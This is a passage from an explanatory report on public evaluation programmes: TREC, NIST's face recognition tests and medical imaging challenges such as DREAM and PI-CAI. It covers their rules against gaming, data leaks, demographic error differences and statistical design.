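TREC discourages gaming mainly by limiting how companies can use good results. Every participating organisation must sign NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which bans press releases to national media and advertisements that use the scores. Participants also can't compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests. NIST can exclude anyone who breaks the rules. It still publishes every run, including poor ones, under the name of the organisation that submitted it.

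NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* gives a practical reason for the ban. A company may enter a research prototype instead of the product it sells, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. Such scores are useful to researchers but could mislead a buyer.

NIST has enforced the rule at least once. ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012) quotes the official report on the 2011 Legal Track, which tested software for finding evidence in large sets of documents. The report states that TREC had barred one participant for advertising invalid comparisons. It didn't name the company, but according to a press story quoted in Durusau's *TREC Document Review Project on Hiatus, Recommind Asked to Withdraw* (2012), the software firm Recommind confirmed that it had been asked to leave for sharing results too early. The 2012 Legal Track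 was cancelled at about the same time, though the story doesn't attribute the cancellation to the dispute.

TREC's rule works because a company that tops one of its tables can't advertise the result, whereas Baidu could announce its record ImageNet score. A public platform meant to help hospitals or government departments choose a product can't copy this rule, because buyers need to be able to use its scores.

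### Who chooses the tasks

Participants strongly influence what TREC measures. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) states that the choice of tracks depends on the interests of participants and sponsors and on whether the problem suits TREC. Each track needs a volunteer coordinator and enough teams that want to enter. The coordinators listed in NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 are mostly academics, with a few from companies such as Microsoft and Snowflake. Companies can also supply data. The 2025 product-search track used documents and queries from an earlier contest run by Amazon.

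This would look like capture in a regulator. The danger is smaller at TREC because no company needs a good score to sell anything, and because NIST's assessors have usually made the judgments. The more likely problem is neglect, since TREC probably won't test something that no team wants to work on, however much the public might want to know the answer.

The government's interests have also shaped the programme ever since DARPA paid for the first collection. In one current track, systems write reports from news in several languages, including Russian and Chinese. Another track models an expert who follows a subject from day to day. Both tasks resemble an intelligence analyst's work, although journalists and researchers do similar work.

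This influence can improve a test. Church and Hestness report that their colleague Jack Godfrey saw a large gap between how systems did on standard academic tests and on the real tasks that sponsors cared about. Funding agencies responded by encouraging work on surprise languages and on problems with little training data. Choosing the subject of a test also gives a sponsor much less control than deciding whether to publish the results.

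### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned the research organisation RTI International to estimate TREC's economic effects from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues compared what happened with a hypothetical case in which no public agency had supported TREC. They interviewed experts and ran an online survey that drew 404 responses, 93 of them from the United States. Their main method was contingent valuation, or asking people directly how much something is worth to them.

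TREC cost its public and private backers about $29 million over the period, in 2009 dollars, and participants spent about $1 million more to use it. Rowe and colleagues estimated the benefits at $105 million for the researchers and organisations covered by the survey, or $153 million when scaled up to the whole country. After discounting costs and benefits at 7% a year, which gives earlier amounts more weight, they estimated that each dollar spent returned $3.35 for the surveyed group or $5.07 nationally.

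The cost estimates are much more reliable than the benefit estimates. People who answer a contingent valuation question don't have to pay the amount they state, and here they also had to imagine what their work would have been like without TREC. In its survey plan, NIST argued that researchers were the best people to judge, but they were also the people who had received the data. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used TREC's test collections, so the survey included hardly anyone who had found them useless.

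The estimate for web search is especially doubtful. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving the field, but told the researchers that its influence on web search had been weaker since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. This doubt doesn't affect the two ratios, because they leave out the time saved by people using search engines. Even if the true benefits were a third of the lower estimate, they would have roughly equaled TREC's cost.

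### TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC has lasted 34 years. Participation peaked at 121 groups in 2011, fell to 46 in 2023 and recovered to 73 in 2025. Many of the new entrants probably came for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches for documents and writes an answer that cites them. The main track on this drew 23 groups in 2025, more than any other track.

The 2025 meeting took place online in December, and NIST postponed one of the planned tracks. Soboroff and Awad mention an "uncertain and challenging calendar", which probably refers to the federal shutdown that autumn. For 2026, NIST cut the number of tracks from ten to seven and merged two related programmes, one for video and one for language processing, back into TREC. It planned to return to an in-person meeting in November.

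The terms for 2027 are more worrying. NIST says it can't predict its resources that far ahead, and every proposal has to include a plan for writing topics and judging results without NIST. All the current tracks had to reapply. NIST still hopes to provide assessors where it can. If it can't, the volunteers who run a track may have to find their own judges, and TREC would lose some of its independence for lack of money, even though no one had tried to take control of it.

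Language models have also made judging more work. In a traditional search test, a judgment about a document can be reused whenever another system returns it, but a written answer is different every time. To mark one, an assessor lists the facts or questions that a good answer should cover, checks whether the cited documents support each sentence, and matches the sentences to the list. Soboroff and Awad say that this is labour-intensive and doesn't produce a test that others can reuse.

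Some researchers therefore want language models to do the judging, which would help when human assessors are scarce. The main objection is that the test may fail to reward systems that are better than the judging model at identifying relevant documents. If a system finds a relevant document that the model wrongly marks as irrelevant, the system loses a point. Competing systems may also be built on the same model that judges them.

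NIST describes automatic judging as a research topic rather than accepted practice, but acknowledges that research on written answers needs it. Track organisers may use it if they show that it works, and reproducing the rankings from past TRECs isn't enough. That seems right, because a model might rank familiar systems correctly and still fail on a new kind, or it might have been trained on the old judgments. A new track called AutoJudge tests automatic judges. Teams submit a model's labels for runs that humans haven't yet assessed, and the organisers later compare these labels with the human judgments.

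Even human judging can expose questions to AI companies. For one 2025 track, NIST's assessors sent draft questions to three current language models and rewrote them until none gave a satisfactory answer. If those models ran on their developers' servers, the companies received the questions before the contestants did.

### Competitions and a sealed exam

The Kaggle staff would treat those questions as already leaked. They argue that evaluators should consider a test compromised as soon as someone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that standard, evaluators can almost never repeat a trustworthy test exactly, so the staff would give up some reproducibility and repeat the procedure with new tasks. Competitions supply new tasks regularly and have many teams attempt them within a fixed period.

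They also have long experience with leaks. In a contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so competitors could predict the answers from the timestamps. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the test data. A public evaluator could make either mistake even if its server were secure.

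Kaggle hosts competitions, so its staff have an interest in the conclusion. Competitions also measure something different from a general-purpose model's ability, because teams know the task in advance and build for it. Winning may therefore depend more on a team's ingenuity than on the underlying model.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose to solve this with an event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. They cite TREC's new topics and central judging as a precedent, but they would also keep the type of task secret beforehand. Developers would commit to a fixed version of a model before seeing the problems. The organisers would then run every entry with the same software and settings, and publish the problems and scoring code afterwards. Before the event, they would post a digital fingerprint of the encrypted problems so anyone could later check that nobody had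 swapped them.

Testing many versions privately would help a developer less here than on Chatbot Arena. The developer could still choose its strongest model, but it couldn't choose the one that happened to do best on the sealed problems. Using each problem once also reduces the damage when a closed model's owner sees the problem, since the organisers will publish it anyway.

The organisers still couldn't verify what was running on the owner's servers. A company might change the model during the event or give it forbidden tools, and Cruz and Aji admit that a promise to keep the version fixed can't prevent this. They would report results for closed models separately, as deserving less confidence. Being unable to verify closed models is a serious limitation for a public evaluator, because many of the strongest models are closed.

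Cruz and Aji raise other objections to their own proposal. A handful of tasks might favour whichever abilities the committee happened to choose. A bug in the common software could affect every score, and the organisers would then have to rerun all the entries. They would also need to recruit good problem-setters, who would have to keep their work secret and, under the simplest rule, stay out of that year's contest. Cruz and Aji suggest that even one event a year would be useful, but developers release new models much more often, so many would be on sale for months before they were tested. No one had run a pilot when Cruz and Aji published the idea, whereas TREC has already shown that a government institute can write a new test every year for three decades.

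## NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's face recognition programme keeps its test photographs private and reuses them for years, whereas TREC releases its old tests. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers and publishes the scores. Good scores help companies sell software, so the programme has long tested the use of private data under commercial pressure.

### From occasional contests to a permanent test

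The series began in the 1990s with FERET. According to NIST, this government programme sponsored face recognition research, collected a database of faces and measured progress. Tests followed in 2000, 2002 and 2006 under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists 22 participating organisations from 10 countries, including Samsung, Toshiba and several universities.

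From May 2004 to March 2006, NIST ran the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, which gave researchers photographs for developing their algorithms and aimed for a tenfold improvement on the 2002 results. NIST then tested whether they had reached that goal in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006, using images it had withheld from them.

In 2017 NIST replaced these occasional contests with a continuous test. Developers could submit whenever they were ready, but no more than once every 120 days (Biometric Update, *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*). The first track covered verification, or one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. NIST later added identification, or one-to-many searching, in which software looks for one person in a whole database. By April 2019 there were also tracks for image quality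 and for detecting morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces so that both might use one passport (NIST 2019).

NIST has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as estimating age. Neurotechnology, a participating company, dates the change to July 2023 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), but NIST says the old name ended in May 2024. The submission rules stayed the same, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025).

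### What happens to a submission

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, set out the procedure. A developer first signs a participation agreement. The developer must write from an organisation's email address, since NIST rejects Gmail and similar accounts, and must have a real web presence. These checks make it harder to enter under many accounts, as Baidu did in the ImageNet contest.

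The developer then sends its software as a compiled library, a file that a computer can run but that people can't easily read. Every library must use the programming interface that NIST specifies, so that NIST can run them all in the same way. NIST (2020) calls these libraries black boxes and does not describe how the algorithms inside them work. This arrangement protects the company's trade secrets and keeps the photographs at NIST. Face recognition companies usually ship software to their customers anyway, so the requirement is easier for them to meet than for a company that sells only online access to its model.

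NIST first runs the software on a few images to confirm that it gives the same output on NIST's machines as on the developer's. Next, NIST times the software. If the program is too slow or keeps crashing, NIST stops and asks for a better version. Otherwise it runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. NIST republishes the whole comparison each time a new algorithm finishes, so a university's old entry appears beside a company's new one.

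NIST keeps only each developer's two latest algorithms on its main pages and normally runs only those two on new image sets. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an older algorithm could be better than the two listed.

### The rules against gaming

Developers may submit once every four months. NIST says it set this rule to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data and how much computing it has to pay for.

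This rule appears to allow little tuning. Neurotechnology's current entry is number 021, which is probably its 22nd because NIST seems to count from zero. If a program wrongly rejects 0.2% of genuine pairs and NIST tests it on a million independent ones, the standard error is about 0.0045 percentage points, and the luckiest of 22 equally good entries would look better than it is by less than 0.01 points. A developer can still slowly learn from its scores which kinds of change help on these images, but 22 scores are far fewer than the 10,000 that the ARC Prize returned on 100 puzzles.

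NIST supplies no training images and forbids software to adapt to the images it processes during the test. Customers nearly always use face recognition software without retraining it on their own photographs, so NIST tests it the same way. The rule also keeps the test images out of training sets.

The software may not contact a server or open any resource other than the computer's main memory, unless the interface allows it. The FAQ gives no reason, but a connected program could send the photographs to its developer or ask a person for the answer. If NIST detects an attempt, it will stop all of the organisation's tests and delete all its reports. It may also disclose the violation and "take additional steps".

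NIST also puts the comparisons in random order, so that software can't guess from the sequence whether two photographs match. In the radio telescope contest described earlier, the order of the data gave clues to the answers.

These rules don't cover copies of the images outside NIST. The photographs come from the working databases of government agencies, and a company that supplies those agencies may handle some of the same ones. Companies customarily ship their software without retraining it, which reduces this risk, but NIST can't eliminate the risk by securing its own machines.

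### Two kinds of error

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, *T*, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. Call two photographs of one person a genuine pair, and photographs of two different people an impostor pair. The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are then

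FMR(*T*) = impostor pairs scoring *T* or more ÷ all impostor pairs

FNMR(*T*) = genuine pairs scoring below *T* ÷ all genuine pairs

At a passport gate, a false match lets in someone carrying another person's passport, and a false non-match sends the passport's rightful holder to a staffed desk. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common. To compare programs fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold to give the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates.

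Neurotechnology summarised the results as they stood on 19 October 2026, when NIST listed 451 developers:

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned 45° or more | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
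| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best program for matching visa photographs to border photographs would turn away 14 in every 10,000 honest travellers, and the median program would turn away 78. At unattended kiosks, where people often look down or stand partly outside the frame, even the best program fails for about one person in 30.

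### Why the test needs so many faces

Measuring a very low false match rate takes a great many comparisons. A rough guide is the "rule of 30", which NIST (2015) credits to a paper by Doddington and colleagues. Under this rule, a tester must observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one.

The rule follows from how random counts vary. If a test produces 30 independent errors on average, the standard deviation is about √30, or 5.5. In 90% of tests, the count will fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the average, which is about 9 errors, or 30% of 30. If the true error rate is one in a million, it takes about 30 million independent impostor comparisons to produce 30 errors on average. Stopping a test at the 30th error misuses the rule, because the length of the test then depends on when the errors occur.

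A related "rule of three" covers tests with no errors. After *N* independent comparisons without a false match, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false match rate is below about 3/*N*. Three million such comparisons would therefore support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, but wouldn't show how far below.

About 7,750 photographs of different people can be paired in 30 million ways, but each photograph would appear in thousands of pairs, so one blurred or mislabelled picture could distort thousands of results. Making 30 million pairs using each person only once would take 60 million people. NIST doesn't have photographs of that many, but its mugshot and border collections each cover more than a million people. One laboratory study that NIST reviewed had 363 volunteers. One photograph of each gives about 66,000 pairs, in which software with a false match rate of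 one in a million would probably make no false matches.

A tester needs even more comparisons to report separate results for different groups. NIST's later demographic tables divide people by sex, five age groups and five regions of birth, which makes 50 groups. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, each group needs about a million comparisons to produce 30 false matches.

A few technology companies may hold as many photographs as government agencies do, but they could hardly be neutral judges of software that they or their rivals sell. The agencies also have records of who is supposed to be in each photograph, so NIST doesn't need to pay people to label them.

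### The 2019 demographic study

The programme's most widely discussed report is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published in December 2019. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people to measure how error rates differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth. The images came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

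Only the mugshots had labels for race. For the other sets, the researchers used country of birth as an approximation and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

NIST's tests also used one threshold for everybody. Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold for each group so that all groups had the same false match rate, and then compared false non-matches. This hides any difference in false matches. A real passport gate can't adjust its threshold this way, because the identity of the person standing in front of it is unknown.

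Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photographs, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe, though several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had rates two to five times as high as men's, and children and old people also had higher rates. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

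False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor below three. Black people had the lowest rates in mugshots, which police take under standard lighting. But in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

The study did not investigate causes. Grother told NIST that the results from Asian developers were an encouraging sign that more varied training data might help. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* later reported that false non-matches depend strongly on photograph quality, while false matches also occur with excellent photographs and can arise when the training data contain too few people from a group.

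### How to read a hundredfold difference

Critics of face recognition treated the study as proof of bias. MIT Technology Review overstated the results when it wrote that almost 200 algorithms had done worse on nonwhite faces, since NIST found differences in most of the algorithms but not all.

The industry saw the same results as good news. Writing for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, Parker (2020) pointed out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that a false match rate can be many times higher for one group and still be low. Only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. In one of NIST's examples, the rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the best algorithms showed vanishingly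 small differences between groups, and stressed that NIST lets anyone submit an algorithm.

Both sides quote real figures, and which one matters depends on how people use the software. Suppose a shop's software compares each customer, one by one, with 100 people on a watch list, all from the customer's own demographic group. At the rates in Parker's example, an innocent white man has about a 1% chance of matching somebody on the list, and an innocent Black woman has about a 9.5% chance. A stricter threshold would lower both figures but wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

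Parker was right that some highly accurate identification algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives. NIST names six developers whose algorithms achieved this, including Idemia and NEC, so large gaps aren't inevitable. His argument about police work is weaker. When investigators search for the 50 most similar faces, the software always returns 50, and Parker quotes NIST's remark that differences in false positives are then immaterial. But Grother and colleagues add that the outcome then depends entirely on the person who reviews the list, and that studies have found human reviewers to be poor or very inconsistent at the task.

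Parker also found that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia, against 0.07% for those born in neighbouring Ethiopia, although he considers the two countries' largest ethnic groups closely related. He suspected labelling errors or differences in how officials took the pictures. If one person has two files under different names, for example, a correct match between them would count as an error. His suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it because the images are sequestered. NIST publishes the test's design and many results, including more than 1,200 pages of charts for this study, but readers can't use these to tell whether individual labels are correct.

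### What the ranking rewards

NIST had sent developers data on these differences since 2017, hoping they would reduce them. By 2019 Grother and colleagues recognised that developers mainly wanted to lower their overall false non-match rate, the most prominent number in the tables. The researchers planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups.

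Some developers' algorithms became less accurate for certain groups. VentureBeat's *NIST benchmarks show facial recognition technology still struggles to identify Black faces* compared later results with those of June 2019. NtechLab's newest algorithm made fewer false matches among white men and women, but its false match rate for Black men roughly doubled, from just over 0.25% to nearly 0.5%.

In 2022, NIST published a second demographic report, on how to summarise differences between groups. It now has public tables that list each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across the groups and the ratio between the two, so buyers can compare products on these differences.

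Demographic gaps remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes an algorithm for one-to-many searches that raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as often for West African women. NIST cautions that these figures depend on who is in the database. Groups with more people in it have more chances of a false match, and it held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women.

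If false alarms come almost entirely from a woman's own group, a rough correction, dividing by the size of each group, leaves a gap of about 60 times for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. The two gaps are therefore closer in size than the published ratios suggest. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found that differences also persisted in the one-to-one results of September 2026. Publishing a score for equal treatment has made the problem visible, but companies seem to compete less hard on that score than on overall accuracy.

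### Prototypes, portraits and absent companies

The software that NIST tests may differ from anything the company sells or plans to sell. Developers send prototypes from their research labs, and the validation run checks only that the file works as the developer intended. NIST describes its tests as measuring an algorithm's core capability, and Grother and colleagues advise anyone who runs a face recognition system to test the actual software on their own images.

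Critics also object that NIST's images are too good. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, called the 2019 results a best case, because police also use the technology on blurred surveillance footage. That study used no images from the internet or surveillance video. Grother and colleagues reply that they found large differences even in high-quality photographs, that the border images were of lower quality, and that many real systems use good portraits. This is a fair defence of the test for passports and visas, but not for shops with ceiling cameras. The kiosk results show that accuracy can fall sharply when nobody supervises the picture.

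Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. Amazon did not submit Rekognition, its face recognition product, for the 2019 study, and Privacy SOS noted that this wasn't the first time. Still, the 99 developers in that study made up most of the industry, and the number of developers on the one-to-one list has since grown to 451.

From October 2026, NIST requires new entrants to its one-to-many test to first reach a minimum standard in one-to-one matching, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). This should save computing time. It will also make the field look better, because the weakest newcomers will no longer appear in the results.

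### Scores as advertisements

TREC forbids participants to advertise their scores, but advertising is one of the main reasons to take part in face recognition tests. The American company ROC (2025) announced that it ranked first among Western vendors and third in the world for matching visa and border photographs. Two months earlier, its competitor Paravision had claimed the best overall result among vendors from the Americas and Europe, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

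Both claims could be true. NIST reports results for several scenarios in each of two tracks, and a company can cite whichever it prefers and leave out competitors from other continents. NIST's reports include a notice that naming a product implies no endorsement, but probably few people who see only the advertisement read it. A careful buyer can still check the full tables for companies missing from the press release.

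The advertising also gives NIST some power over the companies. They take part voluntarily, let NIST publish whatever it finds, and have a reason to obey the rules. The risk would be greater if NIST depended on any particular company, but it has hundreds of entrants.

NIST's closer ties are to other parts of government. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied the photographs for the 2019 study, and some of these agencies were already using the technology. They could stop sharing images if they disliked the results. The study's findings were awkward for both the agencies and their suppliers, which is modest evidence that this pressure hasn't determined what NIST publishes.

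### Photographs taken for another purpose

The people in these pictures didn't agree to have them used to test commercial software. They were photographed while applying for a visa, crossing a border or under arrest, and most could hardly have refused. NIST has also tested software on images of child sexual exploitation, whose victims didn't consent to the images or to their use in testing.

NIST emphasises that it took no images from social media for the 2019 study, and Grother and colleagues note that agencies had collected all four sets of photographs for authorised travel, immigration or law enforcement purposes. Those purposes explain why the government holds the photographs, but they don't show that the people pictured would accept their use in face recognition tests.

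A better defence is that developers never receive the photographs and can't train on them, so the test exposes people much less than a public dataset would. A few hundred volunteers couldn't replace the photographs, for the statistical reasons above, and if people could opt out, the groups most wary of the police might disappear from the results. The public also learns from the tests, since the 2019 study used these photographs to show that the software made more mistakes about some of the groups pictured in them. As for the exploitation images, the biometrics industry counts identifying exploited children among the technology's benefits, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*.

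But companies also use the scores to sell surveillance systems, which may later search for the people in the test images. Keeping the images secret protects those people from exposure but doesn't replace their consent. Legislators are better placed than NIST's engineers to decide whether the public benefit justifies using the images without consent.

### The interruptions of 2025

Biometric Update reported that NIST suspended its face and iris tests in the summer of 2025, until 8 September, to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets. New images reduce the advantage of software that developers have tuned to the old ones over years of submissions. While the tests were suspended, no other evaluator could run them for developers on the same photographs.

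The federal government shut down that autumn. In November, NIST's page for the programme had a notice that most of the website was not being updated because Congress had not approved funding.

The tests had resumed by the end of the year. *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (Biometric Update, 2026) reported that the identity company Entrust submitted an algorithm in December and appeared in the results of 23 January 2026. NIST published further one-to-one results in March and September, and FATE updates on age estimation in February and May.

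The programme is easier to keep going than TREC, which may have to find its own assessors for 2027. Computers do all the scoring, and border officers and police create new labelled photographs every day in their ordinary work. NIST still needs staff, computers and the agencies' permission to use the pictures.

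## Medical imaging challenges

Labelled medical scans are much harder to get than the photographs in NIST's face recognition tests. Hospitals hold the scans under privacy rules, and it can take a biopsy and years of follow-up to confirm whether a patient had cancer. Universities and professional societies run most tests of medical imaging software, often with public grants. They call these tests challenges, and each one gives teams a shared task, such as finding tumours or tracing the outline of an organ.

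*Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) counted 150 challenges up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks. Half of the tasks belonged to one annual conference, Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention (MICCAI). The median test set had only 20 cases.

### How Grand Challenge works

Many challenges now run on Grand Challenge, a non-profit website that began at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. In late 2026 Grand Challenge listed 420 challenges and more than 137,000 users. The organisers of each challenge supply training scans, test scans, a description of the task and the metrics, according to Euro-BioImaging's *Grand Challenge*. Teams download the training scans and develop their software. The platform then runs the software on the hidden test scans, applies the organisers' scoring code and updates a leaderboard.

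In many older challenges, organisers kept the answers secret but let teams download the test scans and upload only their predictions. *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* (Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) points out that a team could look at the scans and correct its software's output by hand. The paper suggests that organisers either mix the real test cases with decoys that don't count towards the score, or keep all the test scans private and ask teams to submit their software instead.

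Grand Challenge's *Challenge Policy & Pricing* requires every task to end with a phase in which teams submit algorithms, and the scoring must take place on the platform. Teams package their software in containers, much as they do for NIST's TrojAI. Submitting software stops people from correcting the output, but the test can still have too few cases or a badly chosen metric.

### Who runs it and who pays

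Radboud University Medical Center is responsible for the Grand Challenge website, and one of its research groups wrote most of the open-source software, according to the site's *About* page. The organisers of each challenge choose the test data and decide how to rank the entries. The platform promises them "complete freedom of judging", so a challenge's quality depends mostly on its organisers.

Grand Challenge charges organisers a base fee of €6,000 for each edition of a challenge, which covers up to €1,000 of computing and storage. It acknowledges that many of its academic users have limited funds and offers to discuss partnerships with them.

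Companies contribute too. Radboudumc's *Radboud university medical center accelerates medical imaging innovation with AWS Cloud* (2021) announced a partnership with Amazon to launch the platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Governments mostly provide funding and don't hold the scans or run the leaderboard.

### Mammograms in two countries

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge ran from 2016 to 2017 and used hidden data on an unusually large scale. Teams wrote software to estimate the chance that a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*).

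Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider, supplied 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women. Teams couldn't view or download even the training scans. They submitted software containers, which the organisers ran behind a firewall for training and testing. The organisers used half of the data for training, 20% for a public leaderboard and 30% for the final ranking. Each team could have at most nine submissions scored on the leaderboard.

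The organisers then tested the 20 best algorithms on a second hidden dataset of 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, which no team had used for training. The algorithms ranked in almost the same order in both countries, with a correlation of 0.98. Close agreement was easier to achieve because the algorithms varied so much in quality.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that software scores a randomly chosen cancer case higher than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1. The best of the 31 teams in the final American test reached 0.858, while the median in the main contest was 0.611.

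To compare software with radiologists, Schaffter and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists. Radiologists caught 85.9% in the United States, and the first of the two radiologists who read each Swedish scan caught 77.1%. They then compared how many healthy women the software and the radiologists would have called back for more tests. The table converts these callback rates into false alarms per 10,000 examinations without cancer.

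| Reader | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 3,370 | 1,200 |
| Eight best algorithms combined | 2,390 | 750 |
| One radiologist | 950 | 330 |
| Combined algorithms plus the radiologist | 800 | 150 |

Neither the individual algorithms nor the ensemble, a weighted combination of the eight best, came close to the radiologists' performance. The ensemble combined with a radiologist's decision performed better than the radiologist alone. But Swedish screening relies on the joint decision of two radiologists, and adding the ensemble to that decision brought no improvement.

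Schaffter and colleagues estimate that combining radiologists' decisions with software scores could spare more than half a million American women a year from unnecessary tests. This is speculative, because they used a formula to combine the scores with decisions radiologists had already made. Nobody tested how radiologists would act if they saw the scores while reading a scan.

The labels probably also favoured the radiologists. A case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within a year, and a radiologist's suspicion often prompted the biopsy. If software spotted a tumour that the radiologist had missed, it got no credit unless the cancer was confirmed within that year.

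The training scans had no marks showing where the tumours were, and teams couldn't add any because the scans were hidden from them. Top teams that had trained on outside scans with marked tumours did significantly better than teams without them, so the contest partly rewarded access to other data.

### Prostate scans

The PI-CAI challenge opened on Grand Challenge in 2022 and tested software that looks for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. It divided 10,207 examinations into four sets. The organizers published 1,500 for training and kept 7,607 more to use for training themselves. Another 100 hidden cases were for tuning, and 1,000 were for the final test.

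According to PI-CAI's *Phases and Rules*, teams trained algorithms on the public scans and submitted them as containers, which the platform ran offline on the tuning cases. Each team then chose one algorithm for the final test. The organisers retrained the top five on the public and private training scans together and tested them again. They planned to train each one five to ten times because an algorithm's performance can vary by chance between training runs.

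PI-CAI (2022) at first let each team submit once a week. In September it changed the limit to once a day for each verified user, so a team of five could go from one attempt a week to 35. That many scores on the 100 tuning cases could easily lead to adaptive overfitting. This mattered less here because each team had only one attempt at the 1,000 final cases, so overfitting to the tuning set would mostly have distorted a team's own estimate of its performance.

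The organisers put a lot of work into establishing the correct diagnoses. A biopsy or surgery had to confirm each cancer in the test set, and patients counted as clear only after at least three years without a cancer diagnosis. Men with a normal scan don't usually have a biopsy, so the organisers took up to 40% of the hidden cases from an earlier study that also biopsied such men.

The organisers then tested an AI system built from the five winning teams' work against 62 radiologists from 20 countries, who read 400 of the test cases. The system's AUC was 0.91, and the radiologists' average was 0.86. When its threshold was set to find the same share of cancers as the radiologists found, the system gave 50.4% fewer false positives.

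The system did less well against the doctors who had originally read the scans. On all 1,000 cases, with both finding 96.1% of the significant cancers, the system correctly cleared 68.9% of the other patients, compared with 69.0% for the doctors. These doctors had the patients' histories and could consult colleagues, which may partly explain why the two comparisons differ.

The organisers reported that they could not confirm that the system was "non-inferior" to routine care. This seems odd, because the difference was only 0.1 points and the confidence interval stayed within the five-point margin they had allowed. The likely reason is in PI-CAI's preregistration, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI*, which required the AI to score higher than the 62 radiologists as well as stay within the margin. The organisers seem to have applied the same rule to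 the comparison with routine care. Many studies require only the margin, and the organisers deserve credit for reporting a result that would have counted as a success under that looser rule.

PI-CAI's results are weaker evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. All the training scans came from Dutch hospitals, and the test set mixed new cases from those hospitals with cases from only one new centre. All the scanners came from two manufacturers. The Swedish half of the DREAM challenge was a harder test of this.

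### How the averaging can pick the winner

Both challenges had large test sets, but most contests have been much smaller, and their rankings can depend on minor choices. Most of them involve segmentation, in which software marks the pixels that belong to an organ or tumour. Organisers usually score this with the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the set of pixels the software marked and *B* the set an expert marked, then

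Dice = 2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where |*A*| is the number of pixels in *A*, and *A* ∩ *B* is the set of pixels that both marked. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0.

Suppose three teams segment tumours in five patients and get these Dice scores:

| Team | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.80 | 2.2 |
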